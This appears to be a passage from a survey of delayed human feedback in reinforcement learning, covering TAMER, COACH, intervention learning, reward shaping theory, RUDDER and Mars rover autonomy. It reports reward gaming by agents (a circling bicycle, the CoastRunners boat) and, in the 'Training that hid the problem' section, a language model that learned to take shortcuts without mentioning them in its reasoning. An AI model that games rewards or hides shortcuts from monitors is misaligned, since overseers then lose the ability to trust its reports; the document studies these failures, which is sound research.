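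MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely and silence changes nothing, so weak praise still strengthens a good action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback, and COACH as one that uses feedback to guide policy updates.

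The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH applied each signal to the action from six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier. It also gave older actions some credit, with a weight that shrank at every step. For ordinary signals, the weight halved in about 0.45 seconds. For a special +4 reward, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could praise a whole sequence at once. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, whereas TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the method worked.

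### How long do people take?

Researchers have made very different assumptions about this delay. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale. Because the ratings were continuous, the researchers could shift the whole record back by a fixed time instead of spreading each signal over a window. They chose how far to shift it by trying the task themselves.

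| Method | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Mountain Car | 0.2–0.6 s |
| TAMER, as tested against COACH | Wheeled robot | 0.2–0.8 s |
| COACH | Wheeled robot | 0.198 s |
| Deep TAMER | Bowling | 0.2–4 s |
| GUIDE | Bowling | 2 s |
| GUIDE | Finding treasure, hide-and-seek | 1 s |

Some of this variation is probably real, since judging a bowling shot takes longer than judging a robot's turn, and a mouse rating may lag more than a key press. But none of these studies measured each trainer's delay and adjusted for it. In GUIDE's hide-and-seek game, people with faster reflexes trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these trainers' ratings matched the agent's actions more closely.

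Even perfectly timed ratings can reflect different standards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the ratings from the same 50 people and found that similar behaviour often received very different scores within one session. They think trainers reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Their plots do not distinguish such a shift from ordinary inconsistency, but the virtual dog experiment is independent evidence that standards depend on past behaviour.

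To handle trainers' shifting standards, Ji and Chen compare ratings only within five-second windows, assuming the standards hardly change in that time. They treat two ratings as equal if the difference is less than 5% of the scale. They also combine the results from many trainers, so that one person's habits have less influence. This makes the ratings more useful for agents that keep learning after the trainer leaves.

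### Why praise misleads far-sighted agents

The simulated robots in the earlier experiments tolerated late rewards because they were far-sighted. TAMER needs the credit rule because it considers only the next signal (equivalent to a discount factor of γ = 0). Giving the trainer's signals to a far-sighted learner and letting it handle the delay might seem simpler.

Human trainers tend to praise more than they punish. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment overall, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

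If praise outweighs punishment along a loop, a far-sighted agent can collect more by circling than by finishing the task. Suppose the yard robot earns an average of 0.5 per step by driving in circles on the gravel, while reaching the charging post earns 10 and ends the run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so the robot never goes to the post. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth only 5, and a robot next to the post will finish. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

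The models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers each became the reward function for a new agent. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The trainers had given their feedback to short-sighted agents, so they never had a chance to see the problem and adapt.

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people directly trained agents with different discount factors (γ). The task was to guide a simulated robot through a grid of 30 squares to a goal. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained a positive circuit. Some trainers adapted. Most trainers whose agents had γ = 0.99 or above gave more punishment than praise, and the agents that reached the goal had received relatively little praise.

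Knox and Stone got better results by changing the task. Instead of ending the run at the goal, they moved the robot back to the start, so reaching the goal no longer stopped it from earning rewards. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned at least as well as short-sighted ones, and they seemed to have learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, but none of the agents with γ below 0.9 did.

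This solution relied on a grid small enough for the program to update every square's value about 40 times per step. In a larger task, a program has to concentrate its updates on the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone added this restriction, the median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, which kept the agent near the start.

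### A trainer who is late, often silent and soon gone

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a program to simulate the trainer so that they could control its faults. Their main test was an 8 × 8 maze in which the agent started five squares from the goal. The maze gave a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 for each step. The simulated trainer added +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 for any other move. It measured distance as if there were no walls, so it would penalize a necessary detour.

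The trainer's feedback had a 0.3 probability of arriving immediately, a 0.6 probability of arriving one step late and a 0.1 probability of arriving two steps late. The agent was not given these probabilities and treated the three delays as equally likely. The trainer also failed to respond to some moves, and in one set of tests it stopped giving feedback permanently after 30 episodes.

Arakawa and colleagues compared four methods:

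- **DQN**, a standard program that learns from the maze's rewards alone, using a neural network to estimate the return from each action.
- **DQN with added feedback**, which adds the trainer's signal to the maze's reward as it arrives.
- **Deep TAMER**, which learns from the trainer alone.
- **DQN-TAMER**, which trains one network, Q, on the maze's rewards and another, H, on the trainer's feedback.

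DQN-TAMER picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1, but the program multiplies the trainer's weight, α_h, by 0.9999 at each step. It falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and eventually becomes negligible. The feedback therefore guides the agent's early exploration, while the maze's rewards determine its final policy.

When feedback was prompt, an agent that added it directly to the reward learned better than plain DQN. When feedback was delayed, the two performed about equally. The delay averaged only 0.8 steps, but it meant that the trainer's feedback was about the latest move only 30% of the time.

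DQN-TAMER performed best overall. Less frequent feedback slowed every method and hurt Deep TAMER most. Deep TAMER also stopped improving after the trainer left, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze. Results were similar when the trainer left early in a second task, in which a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger.

This comparison doesn't show whether the problem was adding feedback to the reward or attributing it to the wrong move, because the version that added feedback also ignored the delay, while DQN-TAMER allowed for the delay and kept the feedback separate. GUIDE suggests that the attribution matters. In that paper, Zhang and colleagues also added human feedback to the task's reward, but only after shifting it back by one or two seconds. Their agents had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same learning program without human feedback, although the advantage was slight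 in Bowling.

The agent's incorrect assumption about the delay did little harm, but it was fairly close to the truth. The real delay never exceeded two steps, the longest delay the agent allowed for. The test therefore provides little evidence about trainers whose reaction times fall outside the assumed range.

Arakawa and colleagues also tried their method on a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera watched a person's face, and a neural network classified the expression. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness counted as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to find its way. If such errors are random, they weaken the average signal to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 of its true size without reversing it. This was only a demonstration and did not compare the car with one that received error-free signals or no signals.

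### Taking the wheel too late

A supervisor can also correct an agent by taking over the controls. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy the supervisor's actions. One common method, HG-DAgger, lets the agent act until the supervisor intervenes, then retrains it on the supervisor's actions. Even without a numerical reward, the decision to intervene is a judgement of the agent's recent behaviour.

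*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies what happens when a supervisor takes over late. Suppose a robot drifts off a path and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree. The recorded actions show how to steer away from a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path, because the supervisor wasn't steering when the drift began. A precise time stamp would identify the original mistake but not provide the missing demonstration.

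The takeover still shows that something went wrong. An earlier method, EIL (Expert Intervention Learning), treats the steps just before a takeover as bad and teaches the agent to avoid them. This works if the supervisor reacts quickly. If the delay is long, the steps just before the takeover include both mistakes and good actions, and the original mistake may be further back, among steps the method treats as good.

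The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence that a robot acted well. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) point out that a robot's actions can be poor even when nobody intervenes. They address this by having later versions of the policy suggest better actions for old situations, but they did not study late takeovers.

Zhu and colleagues noticed several kinds of delay when people supervised their simulated cars. Sometimes the supervisor failed to react in time. At other times, the supervisor saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers expect such waiting to become more common as the agent improves and the supervisor trusts it more. A fixed reaction-time window, like TAMER's, cannot account for this.

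### Asking the supervisor how late they were

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks the supervisor to label each takeover afterwards. They chose four broad levels because people are often bad at estimating exact numbers:

1. The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It has made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within 10 steps.
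3. It is in a critical state and will fail unless the supervisor acts immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the supervisor can no longer prevent failure.

The method assumes that every action has a cost and that the supervisor intervenes once the total cost over recent steps, such as the last 30, exceeds a threshold. The label represents this threshold, α, which is lower for an attentive supervisor than for a distracted one.

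The program can use these labels to compare stretches of driving without knowing their exact costs. If a stretch ended in a takeover at level 3, its cost was above 3. If the supervisor did not intervene during another stretch at level 2, its cost was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse. The program cannot rank a stretch that ended in a takeover at level 1 against one without a takeover at level 3, because the first cost is only known to be above 1 and the second to be at most 3.

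The program trains a neural network to score how bad each action is, so that the total scores for whole stretches agree with these comparisons. A standard formula converts the difference between two totals into the probability that one stretch is worse. Because the same kinds of action appear in many stretches, the network can learn which ones tend to precede takeovers and which appear just as often when nothing goes wrong.

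Comparisons alone did not constrain the costs enough, so Zhu and colleagues also added random changes to the supervisor's actions and trained the network to predict a cost equal to the size of each change. They then trained a new policy to copy the supervisor where demonstrations existed and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else. The agent thus learns to avoid the original mistake, even though nobody showed it the correct action at that moment.

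### Results with late takeovers

To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid using three equally large sets of takeover data. A program acted as the supervisor because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control. The average score fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, a total drop of about a fifth.

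On the high-delay data, LfDI raised the score to 3,863, recovering more than half of the loss. A rival method that learned from direct comparisons between stretches of behaviour scored 3,739. Both scores varied by more than 300 between measurements, so LfDI's 124-point lead was small.

People supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The performance measure was how far the car travelled in the highway task and how often it completed the manoeuvre in the other two.

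| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Failure rate | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Highway | Distance | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Roundabout | Failure rate | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Roundabout | Completion rate | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Intersection | Failure rate | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Intersection | Completion rate | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The improvement was largest on the highway, where the researchers had collected more than 2,200 takeovers. EIL did worst there and failed on every run. Zhu and colleagues think EIL treated too many risky actions as safe, because supervisors who took over late had allowed them.

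At the intersection, LfDI failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger but did not complete more left turns. This may be partly because other cars in the simulation often crashed into one another and blocked the road, so a careful agent could avoid hitting them but could not get past.

Some of LfDI's advantage on the highway came from extra runs in which the car drove without a supervisor and every failure was automatically labelled as level 4. HG-DAgger cannot learn from such runs because they contain no human actions to copy. Without the extra runs, LfDI's failure rate rose from 0.34 to 0.50, still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85.

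LfDI also depends on accurate labels. During data collection, the researchers gave supervisors a target level of tolerance for each run, then asked how late each takeover had been. The targets were wrong whenever a supervisor reacted earlier or later than planned. When the researchers trained LfDI on the targets instead of the supervisors' answers, its failure rate rose to 0.58 and the average distance fell from 928 to 706.

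## Hand-written interim rewards: a bicycle, a boat race and a theorem

Key presses and takeovers need a person to watch the agent work. A designer who cannot provide one can write a formula for an interim reward in advance, so that the agent gets some guidance even if the operator only judges pass or fail at the end. Designers have written such formulas for teams of rovers ("difference rewards", which measure what each rover contributed) and for trading programs (penalties for holding a large inventory). The danger is that the agent may raise the formula's total in a way the designer did not foresee.

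### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), which Knox and Stone later compared with TAMER. A beginner that keeps falling over almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so a reward only for arriving would have taught it very little. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore also rewarded progress towards the goal. At first they set no penalty for riding away from it, and the agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

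A small example shows how strong this incentive can be. A bicycle rides one way around four points, A, B, C and D. Point A is 30 metres from the goal, B and D are 20 metres away and C is 10 metres away. At C, the bicycle can either continue to D or turn off to the goal, where it earns 10 and the run ends. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that ends closer to the goal. Each lap from A then earns 1 for the first step, 1 for the second and nothing for the other two. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth

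(1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 50.5,

while riding straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) ≈ 12.8. The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

Knox and Stone's trainers created the same kind of loop by praising too much, but here it came from a formula in which each bonus looks reasonable by itself. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts made this mistake too. They tended to score each action by how good it seemed in its situation, while the learning program maximises a sum over many actions. Booth and colleagues also found that designers can fit a reward too closely to one learning program, so that it works badly with another. A designer who adjusts the formula until the agent behaves well may therefore have to start again after changing the learning program.

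Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal. The flaw was easy to find because anyone watching the simulation could see the bicycle going in circles.

### A boat that did not finish the race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, which they had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

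The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. A few seconds of video would have shown an operator that the agent wasn't racing, but an operator who received only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people.

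The game's score was the whole reward, rather than a bonus added to a sound reward like Randløv and Alstrøm's, and it was a poor substitute for the judgement the researchers cared about. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but the post reports no test of this. OpenAI also proposed copying human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or learning from many similar games what a race normally requires. Learning from other games could also fail. If most racing games penalise driving off the road only lightly, for example, an agent might wrongly treat it as a minor fault where the stakes are higher.

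### Why some interim rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. They proved that one form never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

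F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof adds up F along a path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to sₙ. With the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these two terms cancel. The same happens at every state between the first and the last, which leaves

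γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends at sₙ, the designer sets that state's potential to zero, which removes the first term. In both cases, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes, so their average is also −Φ(s₀) when chance affects the route.

Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount. The differences between policies' returns stay the same, so the best policy is still the best.

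In the bicycle example, let the potential be the number of tens of metres by which a point is closer to the goal than A. This gives 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The goal ends the run, so its potential is 0. With γ = 0.99, one lap looks like this:

| Step | Naive bonus | F | F after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| C to D | 0 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
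| D to A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Whole lap | | | 0 |

The bicycle loses on the far side of the circle everything it gained on the near side. Riding to the goal also earns nothing extra overall, because F is −2 on the step from C to the goal, which cancels the two earlier gains. Riding to the goal therefore earns only the reward of 10 for arriving, worth about 9.8 after discounting, while circling earns 0.

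The rule about end states is easy to overlook. Suppose a fall also ends the run, and the program breaks the rule by giving a fallen bicycle the potential of the place where it fell. An agent that falls as it reaches C then keeps 0.99² × 2 = 1.96, so it earns more by crashing near the goal than by staying upright and circling.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, except where it only rescales the rewards in a way that preserves their order of preference. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. If reaching the goal were worth 50 in the example, the naive bonus would do no harm, since riding straight there would return about 52 and circling 50.5. But that margin depends on the exact layout and would disappear if another loop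 returned slightly more.

### A head start, but no new judgement

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the interim reward contributes. Many learning programs store an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action and correct it after every step. If Q starts at zero and the program receives F, the size of the correction depends on

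r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the usual reward and a′ the next action. Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

A program without F would make the same correction if its estimates had started at Φ instead of zero. Wiewiora proved that the two programs make the same updates throughout learning and behave identically for many ways of choosing actions.

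The interim reward therefore helps as much as a good first guess would. If Φ is close to the best return obtainable from each state, the agent can tell good actions from bad ones almost immediately. With a perfect Φ, the reward plus F averages zero for the best action and less for any worse action, so even an agent that considers only the next reward would choose the best action. But a designer who could write a perfect Φ would already have solved the task. A misleading Φ leads the agent to explore in the wrong places, and the agent then has to unlearn the guess.

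No potential can make up for a missing human judgement, as the yard robot shows. Its short cut crosses mud, and the operator's −2 for the mud is the only reason to prefer the gravel path. If the robot never receives that penalty, the short cut returns 8.1 and the gravel path 6.6. A potential that rises towards the charging post preserves this order, so at best it helps the robot learn the muddy route faster.

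Suppose the designer tries to express the operator's dislike of mud as a potential of −2 for the muddy square and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the robot receives −1.8 on entering the mud and +2 on leaving it one step later. After discounting, the +2 is worth 1.8, which cancels the penalty. To discourage the short cut permanently, the designer has to add a penalty that does not cancel, and so has to decide how bad the mud is. The operator has not supplied that judgement, and the theorem does not protect against the designer getting it wrong. A potential would not have fixed the boat race either, because the lagoon would still have given the highest score.

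A designer also doesn't always need to keep the best policy unchanged. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied agents that cannot find the best policy because they plan only a few steps ahead or have a poor model of their surroundings. Such an agent can serve its designer better by pursuing a different reward from the designer's own. In one test, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm, but a bird that plans only a few steps ahead often can't foresee reaching one. As the bird searched, the program adjusted the bird's own reward in whatever direction seemed likely to increase the number of worms eaten. This helped birds with short planning horizons and made no difference to one that planned six steps ahead. But the adjustments relied on the designer's true reward at every step, so the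 original problem would return if that reward came from a distant operator.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes a more cautious approach to reward formulas that designers wrote with only some situations in mind. The method treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and keeps all the true objectives that could plausibly have made it a sensible choice there. Suppose a designer wrote a reward for gravel and mud, and the robot then comes across ice. The formula gives no evidence about whether ice is acceptable, so a robot that plans cautiously over the remaining objectives will go around it. Experiments in the paper found that this can reduce the harm from badly specified rewards. The robot may also take needless detours, since it avoids ice whether or not the operator would have minded.

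### Learning how to divide a late reward

A program can also learn an interim reward from completed runs. Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced a method for this, RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards), in 2018. It suits tasks where the agent receives a single reward at the end, such as an operator's score for a whole drive.

RUDDER trains a neural network to predict a run's final return from everything that has happened so far. Each step then receives the change in the prediction:

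hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is the prediction after step t and the prediction before the first step counts as zero. Suppose the yard robot earns 10 if it reaches the post and nothing otherwise. Turning onto the gravel raises the prediction to 8, and passing a narrow gap at the third step raises it to 10. The five steps then receive 8, 0, 2, 0 and 0, so most of the reward goes to the turn that earned it. If the robot had slid into a drain at the third step instead, the rewards would have been 8, 0 and −8.

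In both runs, the new rewards add up to the original total. When the network's last prediction is wrong, a correction at the end makes up the difference. With γ = 1, every policy therefore keeps its return, so the best policy stays the best. The formula resembles the one in Ng and colleagues' theorem, with a learned prediction in place of the potential. If the reward is divided ideally, the expected sum of future rewards is zero at every point, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward alone.

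Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than several standard methods, including some that used hand-written shaping rewards. It also improved a standard learning program's scores in Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

The network can't learn what leads to success until it has been trained on some successful runs, and in a hard task an untrained agent may never produce one. Align-RUDDER, which Vihang Patil and colleagues published in 2022, starts from a few demonstrations. It aligns them using a technique developed by biologists to compare genetic sequences, identifies their common events and rewards the agent for reaching those events. In Minecraft, the agent occasionally managed to mine a diamond, which requires a long chain of earlier steps. Randomized return decomposition, by Zhizhou Ren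 and colleagues (2022), reduces the computation needed to learn from long runs. It learns a reward for single steps by sampling some steps from each run and scaling up their total to match the run's return.

These methods help with credit assignment, but they still need a correct final reward. In CoastRunners, RUDDER would have learned that turning into the lagoon leads to a high score and rewarded the turn as soon as the boat made it.

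### Dewey's reward engineering principle

Dewey (2014) argued in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the intended behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. In Arbital's *Reward engineering*, Paul Christiano borrows Dewey's term for research on replacing a hard-to-optimise objective with an easier one. Christiano expects such substitutes to be necessary where the true objective depends on human feedback that is too expensive to collect often.

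The bicycle example shows that reward design was already difficult for a narrow agent with one simple task, though the failure was obvious and simple to fix. The boat's failure took more skill, because the agent had to time its turns to match when the targets reappeared. A weaker agent might have missed the lagoon strategy and followed the course, and its designers might never have discovered the flaw in the score. This supports the claim that more capable agents make reward design harder, although two failures from different tasks and decades can't establish a trend.

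Ng and colleagues' theorem is a partial exception to Dewey's principle. The cancellation doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, so a potential that is safe for a weak learner is also safe for a strong one. But the theorem guarantees only that the interim rewards don't change which policy is best under the designer's original reward. If that reward is wrong, a stronger agent will usually come closer to the policy that is best under it.

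### Training that hid the problem

A recent case at Google involved a much more general agent, a large language model. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as passing a program's tests without solving the task. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning.

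The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

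If the 26% reflects the true increase in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An operator relying on the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which it hid the reasoning from the training process. In the second run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first. The comparison doesn't show that this pressure also caused the extra shortcuts, which may have come from the rest of the training. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ in a larger run.

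## Mars rovers, which must decide between messages from Earth

Designers write interim rewards when nobody can judge an agent's steps as they happen. Mars rover operators can't watch each step either, but instead of relying on rewards, they check a plan before sending it and give the rover software that can operate alone until the next message. None of this software learns from rewards on Mars, but the rovers are still useful for studying late feedback because their operators have recorded in detail what takes up the time between an action and its judgement.

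### One set of commands a day

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California usually send a rover its commands in the Martian morning, and the rover works through them alone. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes this routine for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. On a driving day, the rover typically observes nearby rocks, drives, and then photographs its new surroundings. Each block of work includes spare time in case it overruns.

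The rover returns its data through spacecraft orbiting Mars, in three to five sessions per sol. Gladden and Waggoner (2025), in *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars, 1972 to 2024*, explain that a vehicle on the surface usually has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day. A radio that could send data directly to Earth quickly would also be large and use a lot of power. Orbiters are much closer, so the rover can reach them with a small radio, but it has to wait for one to pass overhead.

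On Earth, the team checks how the last plan went, decides what to do next, and writes and tests the new commands. For Curiosity, preparing the commands could take more than nine hours. The designers of Perseverance, which landed in 2021, aimed for five hours.

Only data that reach Earth before the team starts work on the next plan can influence it. Engineers call the last relay session that meets this deadline the "decisional" pass. If the rover drives after that pass, the team's latest pictures show a place it has already left. The team must therefore either schedule drives before the decisional pass or plan without a view of the rover's surroundings.

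### Why the wait is longer than the signal's journey

For most of the mission, Curiosity's team has worked only during the day on Earth. Because a Martian day, or sol, is longer than an Earth day, a fixed time on Mars falls about 40 minutes later on Earth each day. *Calculation of Operations Efficiency Factors for Mars Surface Missions* (2014) describes the Earth time as "walking" relative to the Martian time. The Earth time returns to the same hour after about five weeks. For part of that cycle, the rover's end-of-day data arrive late in the day on Earth, and the team doesn't start planning until the next morning. By the time the commands are ready, the rover has begun another sol without them.

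Suppose a rover sends its pictures at 4 p.m. Mars time and can receive commands at 10 a.m. It waits about 18 hours for a reply if the team finishes a plan in time for the next morning, and about 43 hours if the team misses that morning. At Mars's average distance from Earth, radio signals account for only 25 minutes of this, or 1% of the longer wait. A rover that made one decision a second would make about 150,000 decisions during the longer wait, compared with 1,500 during the signals' travel time.

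Engineers call the sols affected by this mismatch "restricted" because the team limits what the rover may do on them. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) report in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* that 41% of Curiosity's sols were restricted. They also examined three stretches of the mission totalling 67 sols. On 12 of those, the rover made little progress towards its scientific goals because it had driven to a new place and the team did not yet have data from there.

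During one 19-sol stretch, the rover had enough unused energy and waking time for an estimated 72 more hours of useful work. A faster radio signal would have recovered very little of that time. Having staff work at night would have helped more, but it would have been hard on them. Gaines and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as newer orbiters replaced ones that passed over the rover at the same times each day.

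### How much delay a remote driver can handle

The length of the delay largely determines how people can control a distant robot. Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues (2012), in *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space*, give NASA's usual division:

| Delay | Usual method of control |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | A person can steer the robot by hand |
| 2 to 10 seconds | A person can still interact in real time, but the robot needs some autonomy |
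| Over 10 seconds | The robot usually needs full autonomy |

For the middle range, Hambuchen and colleagues built an interface that shows the operator a simulated robot alongside the latest report from the real one. When the operator picks a destination, the simulation shows the robot's likely path. The operator can then plan the next command from the predicted end point before the real robot arrives. The robot queues these commands, so it spends less time idle. It must also detect dangers by itself for at least as long as a signal takes to make the round trip.

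*Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Beaton and colleagues, 2025) tested operators driving a simulated Moon rover with delays of 0, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. They completed every route at every delay, but they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a much higher workload when there was a delay. At 6 and 8 seconds, they tended to set a slow, constant speed instead of adjusting it continually. The results don't show how much harder 8 seconds is than 4, because operators at the two longer delays had about three hours of practice instead of 30 minutes and also used a display that predicted the rover's path.

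A signal's round trip to Mars takes 150 times as long as the ten-second limit, not counting the wait for an orbiter or a planning shift. But the rovers are fully autonomous only between messages, and people still decide where the rovers go and what they study.

### What the rover decides alone

Perseverance's navigation program, AutoNav, chooses a path between points that people have set. It maps the ground ahead from pairs of camera images and steers around anything it classes as a hazard. It also compares successive images to work out how far the rover has moved, since wheels can slip. A separate computer processes the images while the rover is moving, so driving with AutoNav is about as fast as following a fixed path.

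*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perseverance drove over 90% of its first 30 kilometres autonomously. That figure includes drives on which it mapped the ground but did not use the map to avoid hazards. The rover chose its own way around hazards for 75% of the distance.

In March 2024, Perseverance reached ground where AutoNav's cautious settings ruled out every available path. For two months, human planners limited each drive to ground they could see was safe. Those drives averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives over the mission. AutoNav did not learn from its failures. Managers asked engineers to adjust AutoNav or find an easier route. The rover returned to autonomous driving when it reached a flatter river valley.

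An earlier fault shows how much work such a correction can take. When rocks jammed the steering, some brakes closed while their motors were still turning too fast, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor five such events in its lifetime, and one motor had three within 156 sols. The team stopped driving and traced the problem to pairs of brakes that shared a control channel. It then changed nine software settings and resumed driving 14 sols after the last event. A penalty after each event could have taught an agent to avoid the manoeuvres that caused it, but would not have revealed the shared channel.

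Another program, AEGIS, lets a rover study rocks that nobody on Earth has seen yet. It finds rocks in a picture, measures properties such as their size and brightness, and ranks them by criteria that scientists have set in advance. The rover then points an instrument at the best match. JPL (2024) lists AEGIS among the programs flown on Curiosity, Perseverance and the Mars Exploration Rovers.

AEGIS's ranking stands in for the scientists' judgement, much as an interim reward does, but the program doesn't learn from the outcomes of its choices. If it picks a rock that scientists find uninteresting, it will pick a similar one next time unless they change the criteria.

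Perseverance can also adjust its own schedule. According to JPL, a planner introduced in October 2023 does this when an activity fails or takes more or less time than expected, or when the temperature or battery level differs from the forecast. Curiosity's fixed plans often left the rover idle because activities usually finished before their allotted time ran out.

### Judging a drive before it happens

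On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. According to NASA, the models used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out waypoints. Anthropic says Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in a language made for rovers.

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements a rover reports about its condition. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

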